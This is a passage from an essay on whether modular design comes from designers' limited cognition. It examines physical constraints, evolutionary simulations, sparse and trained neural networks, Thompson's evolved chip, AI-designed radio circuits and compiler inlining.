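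The exceptions suggest that the link weakens when designers can see the whole design as it changes and act on what they see, which is roughly what Colfer and Baldwin called actionable transparency in an earlier version of the review. Designers can then coordinate without an organisation that matches the product. The open-source projects had this too, since anyone could read all the code, but access alone doesn't make it possible to take in a million lines. A designer with a larger working memory could make better use of the same access, and would have less need for boundaries that follow the organisation chart.

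Alexander thought that many independent builders produced overlap in cities, while in software many loosely connected contributors produced cleaner divisions. These seem to conflict, but Alexander counted the activities of a city's inhabitants, whereas MacCormack and colleagues counted only links that programmers had put into the product. A coffee shop built near a college needs nothing from the college except customers, while a programmer who adds a call to another file usually depends on somebody else keeping a function the same.

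### What physics permits

Programmers can divide a program almost anywhere, but makers of machines have less choice because physical parts affect one another, for example through heat. In 1989, engineers at Draper, an American research organisation, proposed to study complex products such as missile seeker heads and Polaroid cameras. DARPA, the US military research agency, told them to design mechanical things the way others design chips. Daniel Whitney recounts this in *Constraints* (2006), a set of lecture slides, and his argument about the physical limits to modularity is a reply to that advice.

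Chip designers can test standard parts separately, combine them and expect the whole to work. Designers of mechanical products can't do this nearly as well, and Whitney attributes the difference mainly to power. A chip mostly processes signals, which can be very weak and still carry the same information, whereas a jet engine has to deliver a lot of power to be useful.

High power also makes side effects harder to contain. A shaft that carries 20 megawatts and loses 1 per cent of it as heat gives off 200 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred electric kettles use. The heat expands nearby parts and changes their clearances, even if no drawing shows a connection between them and the shaft. Vibration can spread in the same way. An engineer could add insulation or a stronger casing, but in an aircraft the extra weight means more fuel or less cargo.

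In *Constraints*, a later version of the slides, Whitney (2011) calls such connections undeclared interfaces. They are often unavoidable, and they can produce behaviour that nobody can trace to a single module. He concludes that all real systems lie somewhere between fully modular and fully integrated. Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, similarly argue that a fully modular design may not be possible when a product has to be light, fit into a tight space or use little power. The power constraint also applies to electronics, so the distinction between chips and machines isn't perfectly sharp.

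Whitney's argument is about what is physically possible, and it rests on examples instead of a controlled comparison. It doesn't show how often engineers run into these limits, or how often they choose fewer modules for other reasons. But it helps explain why engineers with small working memories still build tightly coupled machines. They would probably find a jet engine easier to design if they could divide it into modules the way they divide a computer program, but physics doesn't allow it.

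A larger working memory wouldn't change the physics either. It could help an engineer notice an undeclared interface before the first test, or make use of one. Dennett thought evolution was better than people at using such interfaces. A designer might, for example, let waste heat from one part warm another and leave out a heater. The product would be lighter and less modular, and the next engineer to move the hot part would need to know why the heater was missing.

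## Simulated evolution and trained networks: modules without a designer

Unlike human designers, who all have small working memories, simulated evolution has no working memory. A program called a genetic algorithm keeps a population of designs, copies the ones that do a task best, changes some of the copies at random and repeats this for thousands of generations.

Simulated evolution usually produces designs without modules. The blog post *Evolution of Modularity* contrasts the messy designs that genetic algorithms produce with organisms, whose proteins have subunits that still work when fused to other proteins. Natural evolution and genetic algorithms both select among random changes, so the difference must come from what they select for or from how the changes arise. Experimenters have tested several possible causes.

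### Measuring modularity

Most of these experiments evolve networks, whose nodes may stand for genes, logic gates or neurons. To measure how modular a network is, researchers usually divide its nodes into groups and compare the number of links inside the groups with the number they would expect by chance. Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, give the formula as

Q = Σ [lᵢ / L − (dᵢ / 2L)²],

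where L is the number of links in the whole network, lᵢ is the number inside module i, and dᵢ is the number of link ends that belong to nodes in module i. The sum runs over all the modules.

Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all. Each triangle contains three links and has seven link ends, two from each of its own links and one from the link to the other triangle. Q is therefore 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. Without the connecting link, Q would be 0.5, the maximum for two modules (for k modules, the maximum is 1 − 1/k). If four nodes that all link to one another are split into two pairs, Q is about −0.17, because fewer links fall inside the pairs than would be expected by chance.

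In practice, a program searches for the division with the highest Q. Such a search will find a division that scores above zero in almost any sparse network, even a random one. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute, whose 2005 experiments started much of this research, therefore rescaled the score:

Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand).

Q_rand is the average score of comparable random networks, and Q_max is the highest score such a network could have. A network with a Qm of zero is no more modular than the average random network.

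Neither score measures what passes along the links. Two groups of neurons may have several links whose effects cancel out, or a single link that everything depends on. A high Q also doesn't guarantee that the modules match the parts of the task, so careful experimenters check that separately.

### Goals that keep changing

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon evolved two kinds of network. The first was a logic circuit with four inputs, x, y, z and w, each either 0 or 1. One goal was to calculate

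(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The other goal had OR in place of AND. Both goals need the same two XOR calculations and differ only in how they combine the results. Goals that change over time while being built from the same sub-goals are called modularly varying goals.

The other network was a small neural network with an artificial retina, four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns on each half of the retina counted as an object. One goal was to report whether there was an object on both sides, and the other was to report whether there was one on either side.

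Kashtan and Alon kept the same goal throughout for some populations and switched between the two goals for others, every 20 generations for the circuits. According to Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012), in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, modules did not develop under a fixed goal. Even populations that started with a modular design soon lost it. When the goals switched, modules emerged and evolution was faster. The retina networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only that part had to change when the goal did. Random changes of goal did not produce modules and sped up evolution less.

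Surprisingly, a population can evolve faster with two goals than with one. Kashtan and his colleagues suggested that this happens because a population with a fixed goal gets stuck on designs that every small change makes worse, and a new goal can move it off them. In their later experiments, the speedup was greatest for the hardest goals.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, worked out the mathematics for a simpler case. The organism is a matrix A, a table of weights that turns inputs into outputs. Its fitness, as Lorenz and colleagues give it, is

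F(A) = F₀ − ε‖A‖² − ‖AV − U‖²,

where V holds the inputs and U the outputs that the goal requires. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The last term penalises wrong outputs, and the term with ε is a small cost for having strong weights.

An example with one output and two inputs, weighted by x and y, shows why varying goals help. The first goal is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, so x + y = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, but a small penalty on the squared weights favours x = y = ½, because ½² + ½² is ½ while 1² + 0² is 1. Both inputs then affect the output. The second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, so x − y = 1. Only x = 1 and y = 0 satisfies both goals, and the output then depends on the first input alone. If the goals alternate quickly, the weights settle close to that modular solution. If the first goal then becomes permanent,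 the penalty gradually pulls the weights back to ½ and ½.

Lorenz and colleagues also report that modularity falls in the full model once the goals stop varying. On this account, modules are a response to ongoing change, and a population in a settled environment would lose them. Extinctions can promote modularity too. When Kashtan and his colleagues spread a population over several environments, it evolved highly optimised designs without modules. Modules emerged when they added extinctions, apparently because modular designs could adapt quickly enough to take over the vacant places.

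### A cost for connections

It isn't clear how many natural environments change in this way, or whether they change often enough. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) raised this objection in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* and tested an explanation that doesn't require a changing environment. Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to use, and long ones delay signals. Selection for fewer and shorter connections might therefore produce modules as a side effect.

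They used the retina task with the fixed goal of detecting objects on both sides. They evolved one set of populations for performance alone, measured as the share of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns. They evolved the other set for both performance and low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of the links. Connection cost counted only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. Each set had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each population.

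| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put the left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt when "either side" became "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

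(The last two rows compare only networks that had already solved the first goal perfectly.)

The networks with an extra constraint did better at the task. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because they had fewer links and so fewer numbers to get right. When they searched more widely for good networks, they found perfect ones at all levels of modularity, which explains why selection for performance alone doesn't lead to modules. But nearly all the perfect networks with the least wiring were modular.

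When Clune and colleagues left out the penalty on links and instead made mutations ten times as likely to remove a link as to add one, the networks became neither sparser nor modular. Penalising the number of links worked about as well as the original penalty on their length, but the type of penalty does matter. In the example with two weights, a penalty on squared strength spread the weight over both inputs, whereas a penalty for each link would have favoured dropping one of them.

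Some of the modularity in these results is unrelated to the task. Clune and colleagues also had networks report whether any four pixels were black, a goal that doesn't divide into left and right. Penalizing connections still raised Q, although less than before. Even among randomly generated networks, those with lower connection penalties tended to be more modular. A penalty on connections can therefore produce boundaries that correspond to no part of the problem, and these would help a human reader less than the split between left and right.

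Penalizing connections under a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as varying the goal did at its most effective, and combining the two produced more than either alone.

### The way changes happen

Modules can also evolve without varying goals or a penalty for links, because of the form that mutations take. Most simulations mutate a weight by adding a random number to it. In *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013), Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues compared this with multiplying the weight by a random number. They argue that multiplication is closer to biology, because a mutation changes the energy of a chemical bond, and the strength of an interaction depends exponentially on that energy.

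Their simplest case again has two numbers that must add up to 1. Populations that mutate by addition spread out along the whole line of solutions, while those that mutate by multiplication collect near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one number is almost zero. If the random multiplier typically differs from 1 by 0.1, a number equal to 1 changes by about 0.1, but a number equal to 0.01 changes by only about 0.001, so a number that happens to become small tends to stay small.

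Friedlander and colleagues then evolved pairs of matrices, A and B, whose product had to equal a goal matrix G. The pair represents a two-layer system, such as signals that act on proteins, which in turn act on genes. Suppose there are four signals and four genes, and each signal should affect only one gene. A and B then have 32 entries in total. Almost every correct solution mixes the signals in the first layer, since nearly any A works if B undoes the mixing. Mutation by addition found such solutions, whereas mutation by multiplication shrank all 24 unnecessary entries almost to zero, leaving four separate channels.

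This worked only if the goal was modular. If every signal had to affect every gene, at most 12 of the 32 entries could be zero, and the result was sparse but not modular. Selection also couldn't be too strict, or the population stayed with the non-modular solutions it found first.

Biologists have proposed other routes to modularity. Duplicating part of an organism's genetic network makes the network more modular, even without selection. Lorenz and colleagues object that this may explain how modules first appear but not why they last when better designs without modules are available. They also cite a simulation in which networks selected for stability developed modules, because modules stop disturbances from spreading. This stability is close to the robustness Sandberg had in mind in his exchange with Yudkowsky.

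### Experiments that failed to produce modules

These effects are fragile. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that varying goals produce modules only at certain rates of change and fail to do so in some types of network. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a simulation of hosts and parasites, modularity did not increase under any combination of settings. The researchers suspected this was because the whole target changed each time, but a version in which only half of it took part did not produce modules either.

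Qin and colleagues had trouble with a standard test problem that Carlos Espinosa-Soto and Andreas Wagner introduced in 2010. Ten genes switch one another on and off, and the network must return to a target pattern after random disturbances. After 500 generations, it must also learn a second target, in which five of the genes behave as before and the other five do the opposite. The obvious design has one module for each group of five.

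Modular networks appeared but remained rare. The fittest networks had an average Q of 0.17 and a fitness of 0.9502, while the most modular ones had a Q of 0.50 and a slightly lower fitness of 0.9482. Less modular networks were also fitter with 15 genes and seven targets. Yet when Qin and colleagues took 40 of the fittest non-modular networks and deleted every link between the two groups of genes, 24 became fitter. Often the fitness rose steadily as they deleted the links one by one. The genetic algorithm could have made the same deletions, and its mutations were biased towards them, but it reliably failed to find these better designs.

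They could not fully explain why. The random disturbances changed every generation, which may have hidden small improvements. But when they kept the disturbances the same, a standard genetic algorithm didn't produce modularity, apparently because the population got stuck among equally fit designs. Greedier selection also reduced modularity, as it did for Friedlander and colleagues. Carrying the ten best networks over unchanged into each generation lowered Q from 0.34 to 0.27.

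We therefore can't conclude from a tangled product that modules would have made it worse, because the search may have missed a better modular design only a few steps away.

*Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) introduces a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, about a project to learn which conditions select for modularity. The team first tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment. Their networks were not modular under either varying or fixed goals, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They had not copied the original selection method exactly, and they left out the logic circuits, so they described the replication as mostly failed.

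Their explanation was that repeatedly switching between the same two goals may favour a tangled network that is good at that particular switch. A modular network can cope with many changes of the same kind, including new ones, but an experiment with only two goals doesn't select for that ability. They proposed drawing each new goal at random, without repeats, from a large set of goals that share sub-goals. Clune and colleagues did get modules by alternating goals in a very similar task, so the effect is real in some set-ups, but anyone relying on it should probably use more than two goals.

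### Networks trained by gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent instead of random mutation. A program measures the network's error, calculates for each weight whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and adds a small positive or negative amount to each weight. These additive changes resemble the mutations that did not produce modules for Friedlander and colleagues. Developers also often penalise the squares of the weights, as in the solvable model, where that penalty worked against modularity under a fixed goal. We might therefore expect training on one fixed goal to produce non-modular networks.

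*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs the pixel's colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Researchers can also display each neuron's activity as a picture.

Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had evolved thousands of these networks. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated their networks to make the next 15. People chose whatever looked interesting, with no set target. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout of neurons, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel.

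The two skulls look the same, but the networks that produce them are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and lasts to the end, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the neurons show a patchwork of unrelated patterns, and the two halves match only in the final layer. Changing any weight distorts the whole picture.

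Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, such as drawing the two sides of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because parts that ought to be independent affect one another, a form of coupling. The researchers compare it to spaghetti code full of copied and pasted passages. Yudkowsky had predicted that an ideal design would have neither modules nor duplicated calculations. The network trained to draw the skull lacks modules but is full of duplicated calculations, so its tangle is not a sign of efficiency.

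The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent caused the disorder, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They expect any method that aims at a single fixed objective, including evolution, to produce similar disorder. The evolved network also started small and grew, while the trained one had its full size from the beginning. In Picbreeder, people also chose which pictures to breed. They saw only the pictures, not the networks, but they were more likely to keep breeding from a picture if its offspring looked like sensible variations. This preference favours networks in which a small change alters one feature at a time, and it may have acted much like a varying goal.

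The skull network is also tiny, and Kumar and colleagues only raise the possibility that large language models have the same problem. One of their examples is GPT-3, from 2020. When asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten in all three. It seems to have used different procedures for the same sum depending on the objects. They admit that such lapses are harder to find in larger models, but point out that, as in the skull network, perfect output can hide a disordered internal structure.

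Large models, however, train on more than one goal, because predicting text of every kind involves many tasks that share parts, such as grammar and arithmetic. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) suggests that Kashtan and Alon's result may explain why image-recognition networks and recurrent networks (which process sequences) become more modular when they train on several tasks. The goals do not need to alternate for this to work. In the example with two weights, x = 1 and y = 0 is also the only solution when the goals apply together. A language model could therefore be more modular than the skull network, even though gradient descent trained both.

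The other pressure, a penalty on connections, carries over more directly to trained networks. A 1992 attempt produced modules in a trained network by favouring short links, but Clune and colleagues note that a later researcher could not reproduce the effect with other training methods. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports clearer results for networks that learn to navigate simulated spaces by trial and error. As the researchers increased the penalty on connections, separate modules emerged for movement along each of the two axes. They found this structure consistently in two of the three tasks. When they raised the penalty much further, the network first responded only to the location of its goal, and then its performance collapsed.

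### Sparse language models and what they cost

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed a much harsher limit on transformers, the type of network used for language models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had just a few links.

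The models learned to predict Python code. The team gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its predictions good enough, and called what remained a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall accuracy.

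The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine links. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later component copies this information to the end of the text. The network can still do the task if everything outside the circuit is switched off, but it fails if the circuit's nodes are switched off.

Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. To decide whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two, one model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close such lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

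This is better evidence for legibility than for modularity. Gao and colleagues measured the size of each circuit, not how well it was separated from the rest. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 links to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 such links. A person can follow what these circuits do on one task, but replacing one would be hard.

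Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Making the network bigger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both simplicity and capability, but the team had trouble keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Part of the extra computing is due to training methods that could improve.

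*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since extended the approach to single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could each be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Sparse models are therefore easier to understand, though they don't require less compute.

Limiting connections improved performance in the retina experiment but reduced it here. The tasks and sizes differ so much that several explanations are possible. One is that random mutation rarely gets many weights right at once, so having fewer connections helped, whereas gradient descent can adjust millions of weights together, so removing connections mostly reduced capacity. If so, modules help a weak search process more than a strong one. This would broaden the bounded-cognition explanation from limits on memory to limits on search.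 A more capable designer would then have less to gain from modules, even if it had no working memory in the human sense.

### Whether an AI designer would face the same pressures

Goals that change but share sub-goals, a penalty on connections, and multiplicative mutations have each produced modules in simulations where no mind did the designing. This rules out the strong form of the bounded-cognition explanation as a general account of modularity. People's artifacts may still be modular mostly because of people's limits, but an AI designer without those limits could have other reasons to use modules.

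Connection costs will affect some of an AI designer's products more than others. A wire on a chip takes up space and energy, but a call from one part of a program to another takes very little computation, and compilers can often remove it. In software, the pressure toward modularity would have to come mainly from changing goals.

Software requirements often do vary in the right way. An online shop that starts accepting another currency still needs its shopping basket, stock records and login page. Other changes affect many parts at once. If a new law lets customers have all their data erased, programmers have to revise every part that stores any. Modules based on the shop's features would be little help with that.

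Varying goals shaped the simulated networks only because each generation inherited its design from the last. If an AI writes a new program for every request, each program has a fixed goal, and these experiments don't suggest that it would need modules. An AI that maintains the same program for years is more like Kashtan and Alon's populations.

Even then, requirements could change too slowly to keep a program modular. In the simulations, the relevant rate is the number of generations between goals, and Clune and colleagues found that the effect weakened when that number was large. An AI designer that revises a program thousands of times between changes in requirements has time to optimise it for the current ones and lose its modules. A human team that barely finishes one version before the next request arrives would be under more pressure to keep them.

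Unlike evolution, a designer can also prepare for changes that haven't happened yet, as Parnas advised. Whether an AI does so may depend on how its developers trained it. If they rewarded it only for programs that pass a fixed set of tests, its training resembled simulated evolution under fixed goals, where modules disappeared. To favour modules, they could have it extend its own earlier programs to meet requirements it hadn't seen, and reward it for how well the later versions work.

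## Circuits and programs produced by automated optimisation

Engineers also use automated search to design circuits that people build. If the strong form of the bounded-cognition explanation is right, modules should be of little use in these circuits, because automated search can design a circuit without understanding it.

### A chip evolved to tell two tones apart

In the best-known example, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). Its output was supposed to stay at 0 volts for one tone and 5 volts for the other.

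Thompson evolved the circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that an engineer can rewire by writing new settings into its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, and he used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours with a simple logical function, such as AND, and pass signals along. Each cell took 18 bits to set up, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

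Many people thought the task was impossible. An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock or filter them with extra components, but Thompson provided neither. A cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, while one wave of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

The genetic algorithm started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. At five seconds per circuit, 5,000 generations took more than two weeks. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed. Like the burglar in Simon's safe example, the search needed feedback showing which partial results were worth keeping.

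The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one essentially copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the best circuit was partly separating the tones, with waveforms that Thompson said would look absurd to a digital designer. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly.

The finished circuit was full of feedback loops and had no modular layout. Thompson found this unsurprising, because nothing in the way he encoded the circuits favoured modules. Only 32 cells were necessary. He identified them with a program that froze cells at a constant output and left them frozen if the circuit worked as well as before.

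Some of the cells that Thompson couldn't freeze had no connection through which they could affect the output. Freezing one of them made the circuit much worse, although no other cell used its result. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Researchers who later probed the circuit found that the cells lay on or beside the path of signals whose timing was critical, and that small changes in the timing of those signals caused similar faults. Whitney would call these links between neighbouring cells undeclared interfaces.

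The same researchers found that the circuit could judge the length of a single pulse. All the activity they could detect stopped within 20 nanoseconds of the pulse's start, yet the output settled on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of its end. Something on the chip must have stored the length in the meantime, perhaps a slowly changing electric charge, but they never identified it. They couldn't reproduce the effect in a simulation or with separate components.

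An evolved circuit might work for months and then malfunction, because no test during evolution lasts long enough to rule this out. This circuit is very unlikely to fail in that way, because it returns to the same stable state during every wave. An engineer can therefore sometimes establish that a design is safe to use in one respect without fully understanding how it works.

### What the usual constraints provide

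Thompson's account of why human designers use modules is close to Dennett's. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would have to consider the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. That is impractical, so engineers break the system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and then do the same at higher levels. Digital logic is one such restriction. If every gate has time to settle at 0 or 1 before another gate uses its output, designers can ignore the voltages in between.

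A larger working memory would help a designer with the equations, but the designer would also need to know the chip's exact delays. These differ slightly between chips of the same model, and no data sheet lists them for an individual chip. Thompson's search didn't need them because it ran about 250,000 tests on the chip itself. The search made up for both missing knowledge and limited thinking, so we can't infer from its success how much each one holds human designers back.

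Without the usual restrictions, the circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range of the experiment, but not outside it. At 43°C, the output for the high tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts, and at 23.5°C, the output for the low tone began to jump to 5 volts.

He also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The previously best circuit scored about 7 per cent lower there, though another member of the population was within 0.1 per cent of perfect. Another 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked less well on other chips of the same model.

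A conventional digital circuit tolerates small differences like these because each gate pushes its output back to a clear 0 or 1. The restrictions that make a circuit easier to think about therefore also allow a factory to make a million copies that work in both cold cars and hot kitchens. Even a designer with unlimited memory would need the copies to work, and so would have a reason to keep the restrictions. This resembles the explanation from changing requirements, except that here the surroundings change and the requirement stays the same.

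But a circuit can be tolerant without being modular. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He wasn't certain this would work. Later designers of simpler devices seem to have achieved similar tolerance. According to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*, microwave devices designed by the college's automated method keep working well despite small manufacturing variations.

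Thompson thought that a human designer would need a significantly larger area of silicon for the same task, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong. His experiment didn't include a human design for comparison. Radio chips offer a better comparison with human designs.

### Radio circuits that look like QR codes

Phones, car radars and satellites contain radio-frequency chips. Engineers usually design these chips from modules with known behaviour, such as spiral coils, and adjust the modules' sizes until the circuit performs well enough.

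In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University published a method that doesn't need those components. James (2025) reported that it combines deep learning with electromagnetic design to reduce the time and cost of making wireless chips. The engineer specifies how a metal structure should affect the radio signals that enter and leave it. The program divides the available area into tiles that can each be metal or empty. A genetic algorithm proposes patterns, and a neural network trained on earlier simulations predicts how each would behave.

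The prediction matters because a grid of 18 × 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ patterns, about 3 × 10⁹⁷, and a full simulation of each candidate would be slow. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the method can do in hours what used to take weeks of skilled work. Sengupta said of the results, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

Engineers have since built and measured several amplifiers designed in related ways. The one in *Inverse Design of Broadband Optimal Power Amplifiers Enabled by Deep Learning* (2025) works from 6 to 18 GHz, delivers about 2.8 to 4.2 watts and has an average efficiency of 26 per cent. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes another, in which a tiled structure combines the output of the transistors. It delivers about 25 watts, varying by about 7 per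 cent either way across the frequency range.

These figures show that the designs work outside a simulator, but not how much they improve on human designs. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports that Princeton's layouts matched those of experienced engineers and in some cases outperformed them. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* summarises a stronger claim by Sengupta, that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Both comparisons come from the people who developed the method, and a research group is more likely to publicise designs that beat human ones than designs that only match them.

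A group at the University of Southern California has reached similar results without a neural network. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes Vinay Chenna's program, which starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral and randomly adds or removes small pieces of metal in up to seven layers. It runs a full simulation after every change and keeps the change only if performance improves. One component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, and Chenna calculated that producing enough training data for a neural network would take decades.

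A commercial factory has made the chips. One power amplifier is smaller than a grain of rice and has an efficiency of over 30 per cent. The search takes a few days to two weeks, while a team of experts might need six months to a year. Chenna says the group can't explain why the shapes work. His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, has designed such chips for nearly 30 years and can't explain why the program's designs are better than his own.

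Engineers may give up performance by working on one part at a time. In one of the USC designs, a low-noise amplifier, each stage looks wrong by textbook standards, but together the stages achieve performance that conventional methods had not. An engineer who perfected each stage separately would have rejected all of them. Dennett expected people to miss helpful side effects of this kind.

This is some of the best support for the bounded-cognition explanation, because human and automated designers are bound by the same physics. Merging functions also saves space on chips, where a square millimetre can cost $5,000 to $200,000 by Chenna's figures. But the programs had other advantages besides not needing to understand their designs. They could run thousands of simulations and had one fixed specification, and nobody had to explain the layout to a colleague or adapt it for a later phone.

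Although the metal structure is tangled inside, it still connects to the rest of the chip at a few fixed points and has to meet a specification there, so from outside it remains a module. According to Electronics For You, engineers using the Princeton method choose the circuit's overall arrangement, and the program determines the shapes.

That edge has been moving outwards. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) lets a program choose the arrangement as well. The method in *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* generates the complete core of an amplifier, including its transistors, in a few days. So far this resembles the prediction that a designer with a larger memory will make modules bigger and harder to read but won't eliminate them.

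### Reading the patterns with a language model

Language models may be able to help people read the layouts. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, on 22 layouts. A genetic algorithm had designed eight of them, five were random patterns, and the other nine were a straight line and hand-drawn loops. The model received each layout as rows of text characters and couldn't use a calculator, a simulator or any other tool.

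For each layout, the model had to trace the possible signal paths and propose an equivalent circuit, a network of ordinary components that should behave the same way. It traced the main connections correctly in all 22 layouts. It described one evolved pattern as a chain of coils and capacitors that lowers impedance (resistance to alternating current) in steps, followed by a coil connected to ground. An engineer can check and reason about a description like that.

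The descriptions were only roughly right. Zhou and Sengupta compared the model's predicted impedances with those from a full simulation, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the largest possible error. The average error for the evolved designs was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for always guessing the standard value of 50 ohms. The model placed most features at too low a frequency, and it identified the intended frequency for only three of the eight designs. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed rather than from its arithmetic.

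The model could also describe the random patterns as circuits, with an even lower average error of 0.15, although nobody had designed those patterns to do anything. A good equivalent circuit therefore doesn't show that the search created parts with separate functions. The reader may have imposed the division, much as Simon thought people do when they draw a face.

Even an imposed division can be useful for repairs. Zhou and Sengupta also gave the model seven evolved designs that had failed their specifications. It could change up to 12 of the 324 tiles in each and had five simulations to test the changes. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. In one layout, it identified a slab of metal connected only to ground, disconnected it from ground and joined it to the signal path. This two-tile change reduced the loss from 0.80 to 0.46 decibels, close to the model's prediction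 of 0.42.

A repair typically took the model 19 minutes and cost $3.60. The experiment did not include a simple search with the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from understanding the layout. The first edits are more informative, because the model made them before seeing any simulation of its own changes. They improved all seven designs, though only two met the specification at that point. Random changes to a finely adjusted pattern would be unlikely to do as well.

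Sengupta's earlier remark that humans can't understand these structures now looks too strong, at least for small ones with a single layer of metal. Electronics For You reports that the Princeton group has one mode that produces more conventional layouts, which are easier to analyse and debug, and another that aims for the highest performance. Engineers can therefore choose legibility over maximum performance, but a company under pressure to sell the fastest chip may not want to.

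### Tools that merge modules

Compilers routinely remove the boundaries programmers put between functions, and few people object. In inlining, the technique Parnas proposed for his index, the compiler replaces a function call with the function's own instructions, which saves jumping to the function and back.

Parnas's index can illustrate how much inlining saves. Suppose the useful work of fetching a character takes two instructions and each call adds six. Printing a character needs two calls, so it takes 14 instructions with the calls and two without them. For 400,000 characters, inlining reduces the total from 5.6 million instructions to 0.8 million, a factor of seven. On a processor that executes a billion instructions per second, this saves only about five milliseconds, which matters in a program that repeats the job all day but would otherwise go unnoticed. Real programs usually gain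 far less than a factor of seven, because their functions do more work per call.

Often the more important benefit is that the compiler can use facts from both sides of a function boundary. For example, a program might contain a function that calculates sales tax for fifty countries but use it only for France. The compiler has to keep all fifty sets of rules while the function is separate, but can delete forty-nine of them once it has copied the function into the code that calls it.

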